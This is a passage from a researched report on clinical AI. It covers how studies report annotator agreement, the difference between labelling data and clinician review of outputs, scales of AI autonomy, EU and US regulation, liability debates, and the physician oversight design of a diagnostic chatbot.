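Sultana, Condorovici and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology*, reviewed 28 collections of cervical-smear images from 2005 to 2025. The published descriptions gave the annotators' qualifications for 27 of them and the number of annotators for 21, most often three. Sultana and colleagues count four datasets (14.3%) as reporting a quantitative measure of agreement, but two of the four measures do not show how often annotators disagreed. One is a rule that the dataset would include only images whose category all annotators agreed on, and the other is a threshold for merging the boxes that annotators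 had drawn.

The other two are actual measurements of agreement. In one dataset, Fleiss' kappa among 16 screeners ranged from 0.568 to 0.861. In the other, annotators agreed 94% of the time when they chose between two categories and 74% of the time when they chose among eight. On a strict reading, 2 of the 28 datasets have a reported measure of agreement. The finer breakdown needs some caution because the review's text accounts for only 23 of the 28. SIPaKMeD, one of the most widely used collections, has no agreement information, so every study that reuses it relies on labels whose agreement is unreported.

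### Older and larger counts

The largest review concerns expert panels, groups of specialists who decide whether each patient has a disease when no single test can settle it. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) covered 318 studies from June 2012 to October 2022, 97 of which tested software such as AI. Forty studies did not report the number of experts per panel, and 44 did not report their expertise. In 66 studies (21%), the reviewers could not tell how the panel reached its decisions. They give no separate figures for the 97 software studies, so reporting in AI studies may be better or worse.

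O'Shea, Sharkey and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, checked 186 studies from 2016 to August 2020 on AI for diagnosing cancer on scans. Only 18% gave statistics on how much annotators varied, 27% explained how they had combined several annotators' answers, and 16% did both.

*A systematic review of natural language processing applied to radiology reports* (Casey, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) covered 164 studies, from 2015 to October 2019, of software that reads radiologists' written reports. Fifty-six gave an agreement figure, with kappas from 0.43 to 1. Eighty-nine used at least two annotators, 75 gave no details of annotation, and only one reported using a single annotator. Single annotators were probably more common than that, because Kulkarni and colleagues, writing about radiology AI in the same year, called one reader's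 opinion the usual practice. Many of the 75 studies that gave no details probably relied on one person or on labels that already existed.

The oldest review, *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013), predates most of this work. It examined 81 panel studies from before June 2012, mostly in psychiatry, heart disease and lung disease. Key information about the panel was incomplete in 83% of them.

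The table shows, for each review, the share of studies or datasets that disclosed each item. A dash means the review has no comparable count.

| Review and sample | Number of annotators | Profession or expertise | Agreement statistic | Rule for disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkhattab and Bokhary, 44 dental AI studies | 84% | – | 39% | – |
| Sultana and colleagues, 28 cervical-smear datasets | 75% | 96% | 14% | – |
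| Kellerhuis and colleagues, 318 panel studies | 87% | 86% | – | – |
| O’Shea and colleagues, 186 cancer-imaging studies | – | 77% | 18% | 27% |
| Casey and colleagues, 164 radiology-report studies | 54% | 42% | 34% | – |
| Bertens and colleagues, 81 panel studies | 78% | 75% | – | 36% |

### Has reporting improved?

Reporting on annotators has probably improved a little over time, but the evidence is weak. The best comparison is between the two panel reviews, since Kellerhuis and colleagues set out to update the earlier one by Bertens and colleagues. The share of studies that gave the panel's size rose from 78% to 87%, and the share that gave its expertise rose from 75% to 86%. The share that explained how the panel reached its decisions seems to have fallen from 88% to 79%, but this is probably because the reviewers used different criteria. Bertens and colleagues counted any statement on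 the matter, while Kellerhuis and colleagues needed enough detail to sort each panel into one of four types. The mix of diseases also changed, from mainly psychiatry to cancer, heart disease and infections.

Two of the AI reviews looked for change over time in their samples. O'Shea and colleagues found that overall compliance with the CLAIM checklist rose with publication year, but only weakly (correlation 0.15). Among the cervical-smear datasets, the average score was 10.5 out of 16 for 2018–2019, 9.5 for 2022 and 12.6 for 2024–2025, with only a handful of datasets in each period. Both scores cover much besides annotation, and ten of the 16 cervical-smear items concern slides and scanners.

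The share of studies reporting agreement statistics shows no visible trend over time. Of the two reviews from 2026, one has the highest share in the table and the other has the lowest. New reviews also don't necessarily cover new studies. The cervical-smear sample goes back to 2005, and most of the dental searches had no date limit. These samples therefore overlap in time with those from the 2021 reviews, and the differences between them may reflect the field or the reviewers' definitions.

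The share of studies found to report annotation adequately can depend heavily on what a review counts as adequate. *Deep learning in rib fracture imaging* (2025) used a short checklist with an item on data annotation, and about three-quarters of 25 studies fully described theirs. *Comparative Performance of Deep Learning and Radiologists* (2022) assessed whether studies had adequately reported how they measured and reduced variation between raters, and six of eight prostate-scan studies had not. Those eight studies met a median of 74% of the applicable checklist items, so a study can score well overall and still report rater variation inadequately.

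To measure a trend properly, reviewers need to sample papers from every year in one field and code them all by the same rules. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) does this for general language-processing papers from 2018 to 2025. Its coders choose from a fixed list of ways to settle disagreements, and they may not assume that a team released its annotation guidelines just because the paper describes the task. None of the medical reviews above uses this design.

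### What authors name and what they leave out

Most studies report their annotators' job titles and how many there were, but fewer report their experience with the particular task. In the cancer-imaging review, 40% of studies had a radiologist with the relevant subspecialty annotate the images, and another 32% mentioned a radiologist without giving any specialty. Of the 88 studies that relied on tissue samples, 7 specified a pathologist with relevant subspecialist experience. An "experienced radiologist" might mostly read knee scans or mostly read liver scans, and a reader would want to know which kind had outlined the liver tumours.

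Studies report blinding inconsistently. Blinding means keeping certain information from annotators so that it can't sway them. About a third of the panel studies from before mid-2012 did not make clear which results the panel had seen. In the later sample, Kellerhuis and colleagues found that the panel had seen the result of the test under study in 18% of studies, which creates a risk of incorporation bias. Most of these studies compared a new test with the existing test it would replace. In another 6%, it was unclear whether the panel had seen the result.

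Individual ratings exist only if the experts first judge each case alone. They did so in 166 of the 318 panel studies, about half. In another 86, the experts discussed each case from the start, and in the remaining 66 the procedure is unclear. Even when experts worked independently, the panel often had two members and the paper did not explain what happened when they disagreed.

Studies report their experts' remaining uncertainty least often. Only 5% of the panel studies asked experts how sure they were. In the rest, uncertain diagnoses were recorded as a plain "yes" or "no", just like obvious ones. Some teams dropped the patients on whom their experts disagreed. Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against this, because removing the hardest cases makes a test look more accurate than it is.

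These details about annotators take little space to report. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* (2026), which tests software that answers questions about blood-cancer patients' records, covers nearly all of them in a few paragraphs. A senior haematologist trained four oncologists on the questions and answer rules. Each patient in the main group was then randomly assigned to exactly two of the oncologists. The oncologists saw neither each other's answers nor the software's, and they could abstain when the records did not clearly support an answer. The haematologist reviewed the disagreements and sorted them into five categories.

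A team with fewer doctors can still report its annotation process openly. In *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (2026), one clinician annotated each hospital report because physicians' time was scarce, and the researchers measured agreement on only 10 reports. Agreement was 92.1% on the 443 questions that both annotators answered, but they disagreed about whether another 139 were relevant. Because the paper gives both numbers, a reader can calculate that the annotators agreed fully on roughly 70% of the 582 questions, which is probably a more useful figure than 92.1%.

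### A panel that kept only its verdicts

*Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (Vaira, Lechien and colleagues, 2025) describes its experts better than most studies do. Two maxillofacial surgeons and three ear, nose and throat specialists, all with more than 20 years' experience, diagnosed 110 photographs of mouths from Google Images, 100 with a lesion and 10 without. They viewed the photographs together and discussed each one until all five agreed. ChatGPT-4o matched their diagnosis for 85 of the 100 lesions.

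Vaira and colleagues did not keep the experts' individual opinions. In the methods section, they describe kappa as "not applicable", arguing that a consensus produces a single label per image. But they could have calculated kappa if each expert had written down a diagnosis before the discussion, which would have given them 550 opinions to compare. At the end of the paper, they list the missing ratings as a limitation and recommend that future studies record them.

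Those ratings would have helped readers interpret the 85%. Most of ChatGPT's 15 errors would look like clear mistakes if the experts had at first disagreed about only two of the lesions, but if they had disagreed about 30, a sixth specialist might have done no better than ChatGPT. No expert received a score, because the panel's consensus was used as the correct answer, although Vaira and colleagues call their work a comparative study with experts.

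The same panel also judged 10 of ChatGPT's 15 wrong answers plausible. The paper does not make clear whether the experts had settled their own diagnoses before they saw ChatGPT's. Some lesions were not confirmed by biopsy. ChatGPT called 3 of the 36 malignant lesions benign, but the accuracy of that count depends on how accurately the panel classified the lesions as benign or malignant.

### Which three radiologists?

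Even a published kappa can be hard to interpret. *MammoExpert* (Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 2,379 breast X-ray images from 1,304 patients. Nine senior radiologists recorded 42 features, such as the shape and edge of a lump, and scored how suspicious it looked. Dai and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 and treat it as confirmation that the annotations are highly reliable.

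One study's introduction states that nine physicians annotated each case. According to its methods section, each radiologist received 150 to 200 cases with no overlap, which would mean that each case had only one original annotator. The study also reports a kappa, which requires labels from at least two people for the same cases. It attributes the kappa to "the three radiologists", a group that its description of the annotation never introduces.

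There are at least two possible explanations. Three radiologists may have labelled a shared batch of cases in a separate exercise, and 0.82 would then be valid for those three people and those cases. Alternatively, the three may be an original annotator and the two-person team that checked the work. The checkers would presumably have seen the existing labels, which tends to raise agreement. The paper doesn't report how many cases or which features the kappa covers, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right. The workload figures are also inconsistent, because nine radiologists with at least 150 separate cases each would have labelled at least 1,350 cases, more than the 1,304 in the dataset.

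The doubt about the kappa matters for the 42 features and the suspicion scores, which are the dataset's main addition to older collections and which the team used to train a model to reason in steps. It does not affect the benign and malignant labels, which came from biopsies and which Dai and colleagues used to measure their models' accuracy. Alex and colleagues, by comparison, specified in a few lines which Scottish brain-scan reports had two annotators and whose labels their agreement scores compare.

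### What silence does and doesn't show

A study that reports little about its annotators may still have labelled its data well. Sultana and colleagues note that they could assess only what was written in the papers, and that a team may have taken precautions it never mentioned or described them on a companion website. For example, the later paper that left out the Vietnamese collection's two senior readers made the test labels look weaker than they were.

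If a paper reports only that "two experienced radiologists labelled the images", the two may have worked independently, or one may have checked the other's labels, so readers can't assume independence until the authors confirm it. Readers can still estimate agreement from other studies. In the largest comparison that Alkhattab and Bokhary cite, two specialists independently read 1,717 dental X-rays and disagreed on 22% of the teeth (kappa 0.56). If a study of the same task gives no agreement figure, it would be optimistic to assume that its annotators did much better, and a difference of two or three percentage points between tools may mean very little. Label errors can raise or lower a tool's score, so readers can't tell from the missing information whether its true accuracy is higher or lower than the published figure.

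Fully disclosing how labels were made can show what a score measures, even though it doesn't make the labels correct. Of the 44 dental studies, 33 stated that their labels came from people reading the same images as the tool. In these studies, the tool's "sensitivity" is the share of the readers' findings that it also found. How far this falls short of measuring detection of actual disease depends on how much of the disease is visible in the image. In jaws from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the inflamed roots that tissue examination confirmed, while a three-dimensional scan revealed 89%.

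Alkhattab and Bokhary work out what this would mean for a tool that simply reproduces readers' labels. Suppose it flags 90% of the teeth that readers marked as diseased and 2% of those they did not. Its sensitivity to real disease would be

(0.90 × 0.27) + (0.02 × 0.73) ≈ 0.26

or 26% instead of the published 90%. They offer this as a scenario, not a correction, because a real tool might pick up signs that readers overlook, or might miss even more of the cases that readers miss. They also describe one commercial family of products with a sensitivity of 92.3% in a test on 20 X-rays, where the labels came from two people reading those X-rays. Against three-dimensional scans, in a study of 334 X-rays, its sensitivity was 47.9%, compared with 65.3% for clinicians. The two studies differed in size, design and patients as well, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

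Outsiders can check the labels in a public dataset regardless of what its makers disclosed, as Rafferty and Rajan did for two chest X-ray collections. Many commercial tools rely on private data that outsiders cannot check, so the developer's own description matters most for those tools.

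## How does reviewing an output differ from labelling data?

Annotators finish their work before the tool is used on a new patient, whereas a clinician who reviews an output is dealing with that patient, usually with the tool's answer already on the screen. The table compares the two jobs as projects usually arrange them.

| | Annotation | Clinical review |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Before use, while developers train or test the tool | During a patient's care |
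| What the expert sees | Often only the image or text to label | The image or text, and often the patient's history and earlier tests |
| The AI's answer | Usually hidden, or not yet produced | Usually visible |
| Time | Set by the project, so hard cases can wait | Set by the clinic and its queue |
| Power to change care | None | Can accept, change or reject the output |
| Who answers for a mistake | Mainly the developer that used the label | Often the clinician, though the law is unsettled |
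| Errors it can prevent | Mistakes the tool would learn from bad labels, and misleading test scores | A wrong output about this patient |

In some projects, annotators also see a machine's answer. The annotators of the Scottish brain-scan reports, for example, corrected a program's labels. A hospital can also make review more like annotation by asking a radiologist to write down an opinion before opening the tool's result.

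### Errors that only one of them can stop

Suppose the hypothetical chest X-ray tool was trained on flawless labels and gets 95% of its test films right. If it does equally well in the clinic, it will get about 50 of the next 1,000 films wrong. The labels can't show which 50, because they describe only the old films, and a new film can differ from all of those.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program that looks for bleeding on head CT scans may do badly if the patient moved during the scan or has had surgery, or if the hospital uses a different scanner. The fault can also lie outside the model. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a plausible treatment recommendation that rests on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Better annotation would not have prevented that error, because the tool's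 output may have been reasonable given the information it had.

Review has the opposite weakness, because it corrects only one output at a time. If the developer told its annotators to label old scarring as normal, a radiologist can override the tool on one scarred lung, but the tool will still classify the next one as normal. To catch every case, radiologists would have to read all the "normal" films themselves, which is the work the hospital bought the tool to reduce. Only the developer can fix the problem, by changing the definition and relabelling the films.

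A badly chosen training target can be hard to notice when reviewing one output at a time. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients need intensive care, and the developer trains a tool on which patients staff moved there in the past. If staff tended to overlook a certain group, the tool will learn to score that group too low. A doctor who sees "low risk" beside one patient's name cannot tell from that record that the tool scores the whole group too low.

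Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, such as a radiologist's correction of one report, from systemic oversight, in which senior clinicians, safety staff and system designers look for patterns across many cases. They add compliance oversight by people such as regulators, who can demand retraining or withdraw approval. A hospital that has only real-time oversight could correct hundreds of errors without discovering that they share a cause.

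### What a reviewer needs

Gaube and colleagues count oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a clinician's signature on an output is not enough. They divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the right information is available and that the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the reviewer is able to act and that a useful action is feasible. Their hospital example is a program that marks suspected bleeding on head CTs, gives a probability and moves urgent scans up the queue.

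The radiologist needs access to the evidence behind the output. This is easy in the head-CT case because the scan is on the screen, and earlier scans may be available too. A doctor who receives only a risk score has much less to check. Developers often add confidence scores or heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the program. These can direct attention to the right place, but Gaube and colleagues list misleading heatmaps and badly calibrated confidence scores among the ways oversight technology can fail.

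Review also takes up some of the time that an AI tool was bought to save. If reading a patient's file takes ten minutes and carefully checking an AI summary against it takes nine, the reviewer saves only one minute. If the hospital has already planned around larger savings, the reviewer will have less than nine minutes for the check. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward staff for accepting outputs quickly.

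A competent reviewer knows both the medicine and the tool. A radiologist who has learned that the program performs poorly on scans taken after brain surgery will check those scans more carefully. A reviewer may also be competent at only part of the task. A family doctor may be good at judging whether a "normal" chest X-ray result fits a patient's weight loss and cough, but poor at finding a small nodule that the program missed.

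The reviewer needs the authority to reject the output, and the radiologist in the head-CT case has it. Formal permission may not be enough if every override requires a written explanation while acceptance takes one click. Gaube and colleagues include willingness to act in their account of a capable overseer, along with skill and access rights.

Reviewers with an independent view have something to compare with the tool's answer. The surest way to get one is to record an opinion before seeing the output, but this takes longer and doesn't suit every tool. For example, if a program has moved a scan to the top of the queue, the radiologist already knows roughly what it found before reading it.

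Finally, there must be a process for acting on a reviewer's disagreement with an output. The radiologist can change the report, ask for a second opinion and file a discrepancy report. Senior staff can then look for clusters of similar discrepancies, and the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected uses and tell the vendor. Without this process, ten radiologists might each correct the same fault and think it was a one-off.

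The evidence for this framework is still thin. Gaube and colleagues tried out their template by filling it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility, but the researchers did not measure whether organisations that meet the framework's conditions harm fewer people.

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues call current human-in-the-loop oversight more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection" in a June 2026 viewpoint in The Lancet, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*. They give three connected reasons. Clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning outputs. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no individual doctor could. Oversight that relies on a single, supposedly neutral reviewer misses intersectional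 harms, which fall on people because of a combination of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity.

Abulibdeh and colleagues' argument about clinicians' constraints applies to the way many hospitals run review, and better staffing might answer it. Measuring how often clinicians catch errors requires experiments, not a viewpoint article. The arguments about inequity are harder to answer with better staffing, because even a reviewer with unlimited time sees one patient at a time. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating AI as one input to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

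They also point out that clinicians in many low- and middle-income countries have extremely large patient loads, so oversight that depends on constant human availability is unrealistic there. This is a good reason not to rely on review in those settings. But clinics that lack the staff to check the tool's outputs may also lack the staff to do the work without it, so whether to use it remains an open question.

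### When review adds more errors than it removes

Reviewers can also change correct outputs into wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss and the second is the errors that they introduce. Review lowers the total only if it removes more errors than it adds:

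e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 outputs from a weaker tool and from a better one.

| | Weaker tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 12 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 8 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 28 |

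The same reviewers reduce errors when they check the weaker tool but add errors when they check the better one. They break even when the AI's error rate is f / (d + f), here 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. A hospital that replaced the weaker tool with the better one and kept its review process would see errors fall from 39 to 28 and might conclude that everything was working, although without the review it would have had only 20 errors.

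The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. With the better tool, reviewers remove 12 errors and add about 20. If the 12 are missed brain bleeds and the 20 are unnecessary second scans, most patients would want the review. Leaving aside its cost, the review is worth having on these figures if the average error removed does at least 1.6 times as much harm as the average error added.

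A reviewer's *d* and *f* can change. A doctor who becomes more suspicious of a tool will probably catch more of its errors but also overturn more of its correct answers. A doctor who accepts everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero, so the review takes up time without changing the error rate. Better evidence and more time help because they can raise *d* without raising *f*. A hospital that wants to know whether its review helps has to estimate both, which it can't do from a count of overrides alone.

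### Reviewers who also set the answers

A field study shows what can go wrong when the same experts both review a tool's outputs and supply the reference standard for testing it. In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that sorts abnormal patches in the mouth into green (no action), yellow (follow-up) and red (referral to a specialist). From June to December 2025, trained non-specialist staff photographed the mouths of 602 people at screening events in eastern Taiwan. The team excluded 533 failed or poor-quality photographs, leaving 4,283.

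Three oral and maxillofacial specialists then examined all the usable photographs with the program's colours visible. Their task was to judge whether each colour was appropriate and to look for anything the program had missed. They worked separately at first, then met to settle their disagreements about 112 lesions. Their final decisions became the reference standard.

The program flagged 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them (17.6%) as high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that it had not marked red, two of which it had not detected at all. Its sensitivity was therefore 12 out of 16, or 75%. Because there were so few high-risk lesions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 50% to 90%.

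The specialists had good reason to see the program's colours when reviewing its output, because specialists using it in a screening service would see them too. But they were also annotating a test set, and seeing the colours created a risk of incorporation bias, because the test may partly compare the program with itself. Suppose the photographs contained 20 high-risk lesions, and specialists who couldn't see the colours would have found them all. The program's sensitivity would be 12 out of 20, or 60%. If a green label, or no label, led the specialists to pass over four of the lesions that the program had missed, those four would be left out of the reference standard and the sensitivity would rise to 12 out of 16, the published 75%. Nobody knows whether this happened, and the published data aren't enough to find out.

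Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that it may have exaggerated the agreement between the program and the specialists. They also point to evidence that the specialists did more than approve the program's output, including the four added lesions and the 112 disagreements. The specialists also rejected 56 of the 68 red flags. But a red flag prompts a closer look than a photograph on which the program has found nothing. The specialists confirmed more than 3,900 photographs as free of lesions, and any high-risk lesion that both they and the program missed would be among those.

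The three specialists agreed very closely before the meeting, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.921. They worked independently of each other, but they all saw the program's suggestions, which may partly explain their agreement. Most photographs were also plainly normal, which may have made agreement easier.

The disputed cases made a large difference to the results. Where the specialists had agreed from the start, 10 of 22 red flags were correct, or 45.5%, compared with 12 of 68 in the full set. A study that dropped its disputed cases would have made the program's warnings look more than twice as reliable. (The breakdown needs some caution, because the full results contain 159 more AI findings than the results for agreed cases, although the specialists disagreed about only 112 lesions.)

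The study also can't show how good the specialists were as reviewers. Their decisions define what counts as an error, so they automatically caught 100% of the program's errors and changed none of its correct answers. To estimate *d* and *f*, researchers would need a separate source of answers. They could have a second group of specialists read a random sample of the photographs without the colours, or check later which participants developed cancer. Liu and colleagues recommend blinded assessment and links to registries for future studies.

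### From advice to delegated action

The Taiwanese program only recommends a referral. Newer systems can also prepare orders, message patients and start several steps of care, which changes what a reviewer approves. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a scale of five levels, from A0 to A4.

| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
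| A0 | Informational support | Display the result and the relevant guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a supplement |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and wait for a clinician to approve it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Place the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the patient's potassium over time and adjust its approach |

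The level applies to a specific task and action within a specific workflow, so one product can be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for booking blood tests. The most important changes occur from A1 to A2 and from A2 to A3. At A2, the system begins to prepare actions that it can carry out, and a clinician has to authorise each one. At A3, it no longer needs a clinician's approval for each case, which roughly marks the change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

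Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who approves 50 prepared orders without opening them hasn't given informed authorisation, so in practice the system operates close to A3. A hospital that labels such a system "human-confirmed" may therefore apply weaker safeguards than it needs.

Liu and Liu want each system to have a written record of what it may do and under what conditions, and a safety case that links this authority to evidence from where it is used. If the conditions aren't met, they say, the hospital should withhold the action, move the system to a lower level of autonomy or suspend it. They say A1 or A2 may remain the right choice, and they don't treat greater autonomy as a goal. Their examples show how to classify systems but don't show whether delegated action is safe. Nobody has yet tested whether different people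 would assign the same level to the same system.

*A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (2026) also places the critical change at the point where a system moves from advice to delegated action, which is Level 3 on its scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, adds that human oversight is most meaningful before actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences. On that view, a hospital with little time for review should prioritize checking orders for powerful drugs over checking finished letters. Neither scale specifies how much checking is enough, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (2026) notes that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as autonomy grows.

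### What EU and US law require

The European Union's AI Act treats annotation and oversight as separate duties. Article 10, on data governance, covers data preparation, including labelling. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

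These provisions match several of the conditions for effective review, but they don't set a minimum time per case or the share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could assign a trained and authorised radiologist but allow only 20 seconds per scan, and the hospital and regulator could disagree about whether this counts as "effective".

*Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes medical AI as high-risk under the EU AI Act. More exactly, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an independent body's assessment before sale, which excludes some of the lowest-risk products. The duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices,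 and to December 2, 2027 for a list of other uses, including the triage of emergency patients. EU medical-device law applies in the meantime.

Bignami and colleagues worry about the cost to small companies. They cite an estimate of up to €29,277 a year for one AI system, which covers all the Act's requirements, not only oversight. They favour human review for high-stakes uses such as diagnosis and triage, but think checking every output is not always practical or necessary. They propose matching the amount of oversight to the harm an error could do.

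In the United States, whether the FDA regulates clinical software depends partly on whether professionals can review the basis for its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports health professionals' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, calls for a plain explanation of the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence. Software for urgent decisions is less likely to meet this condition, because a clinician may not have time to review the explanation.

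Another of the four conditions rules out software that analyses medical images, so the invented chest X-ray tool would be a device even if a radiologist could easily check its results. For software that does qualify, the test concerns what the product allows clinicians to do, so a program with an excellent explanation could pass even if no doctor ever opened that explanation.

Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes extra monitoring requirements after launch that aren't based on a product's actual risk. A new framework for devices would not by itself cover decision-support software that falls outside the definition of a device.

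### Who answers for the harm?

Human review of an output can protect a developer in court even if it doesn't help the patient. Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, spent much of 2026 arguing for a different division of responsibility. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA's issue brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when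 clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses, the contract terms that decide who pays if a patient sues.

Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA turned this into a call for legislation. The AMA wants physicians who use an AI product as intended to be protected from liability if it injures a patient. It says developers should carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It also says hospitals, insurers and others that require the use of a specific product should be held responsible for harmful errors that result.

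The AMA wants to protect the physicians it represents, but it also insists that they have the final say. Under policies it adopted in June, AI must assist physicians, remain under their oversight and never decide on its own. Physicians might therefore expect to bear most of the blame for errors. The best reply is that responsibility should depend on what a person could have known and done. A doctor who ignores a visible bleed on a scan because the program marked it "normal" had the evidence. But if a triage program misjudges a case without the doctor's knowledge and the patient waits six hours, the doctor never had a chance to review anything. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* accordingly asks that physicians get enough information about a decision-support tool to make sound decisions with it.

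Liability rules also affect how carefully people review outputs. Doctors who were fully protected from liability would have less reason to check an output that looks plausible. Doctors who were fully liable might override the tool too readily, or feel pressure to agree with it if juries come to see disagreement as reckless. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) suggests that the standard of care, the level of practice that courts treat as reasonable, may come to include using AI.

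Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws in opaque models are hard for a hospital to find. Martin Hilbert, a University of California professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. But proving where the fault lay is difficult when the model is opaque and several companies are involved. A record of what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer was allowed to change would help a court decide whether the doctor could have prevented the harm.

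## How has clinician review been set up in particular systems?

Someone has to decide who reviews which outputs, when, and with what information before a hospital can record what reviewers saw and did. Published accounts of four systems describe these decisions in detail. The arrangements range from a physician approving every plan to a contract under which physicians will eventually read 5–10% of cases.

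### Signing off a chatbot's plan

In July 2025, researchers at Google described g-AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients by text but must leave individual medical advice to a doctor. Their paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), defines such advice as a diagnosis for a particular patient or a recommendation about that patient's tests, treatment or lifestyle. A separate program checks each of the chatbot's replies before the patient sees it and tries up to three times to remove any advice.

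After the interview, the system writes a note covering what the patient reported, any measurable findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician later opens the case on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician approves one.

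The physician does not have to be available during the chat. Vedadi and colleagues contrast this with Mo, a chat service from the telehealth company Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation.

To test g-AMIE, the team invented 60 cases. Actors played each patient three times: once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases and made edits, without knowing who had done the interviews. Another 19 physicians graded the work before and after the edits.

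g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. An automated grader made these comparisons with the scripted answers. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating them as a ranking of the professions, because they had designed the workflow around an AI and the clinicians had no training in it.

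The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's work. Reviewers accepted its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Graders judged that the edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. When the same reviewers edited the human interviewers' work, they improved the diagnoses in 12 of the physicians' cases and 10 of the other interviewers'. This fits the earlier calculation that review helps a weaker tool more than a better one, although Vedadi and colleagues note that some of the pattern could be regression towards the mean.

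Besides handling the diagnosis, the reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, and their edits improved its follow-up recommendations. They also added safety warnings and sent some patients to more urgent care, changes that the grading scales captured poorly. Even so, the graders thought the reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

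Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a complete text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier Google study. Reviewers found editing the long notes hard work, and some wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient. The study followed each case only until the reviewer chose to send the message or request a follow-up, so it could not show whether a follow-up would have resolved the reviewer's doubts.

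### Reading a sample of coaching conversations

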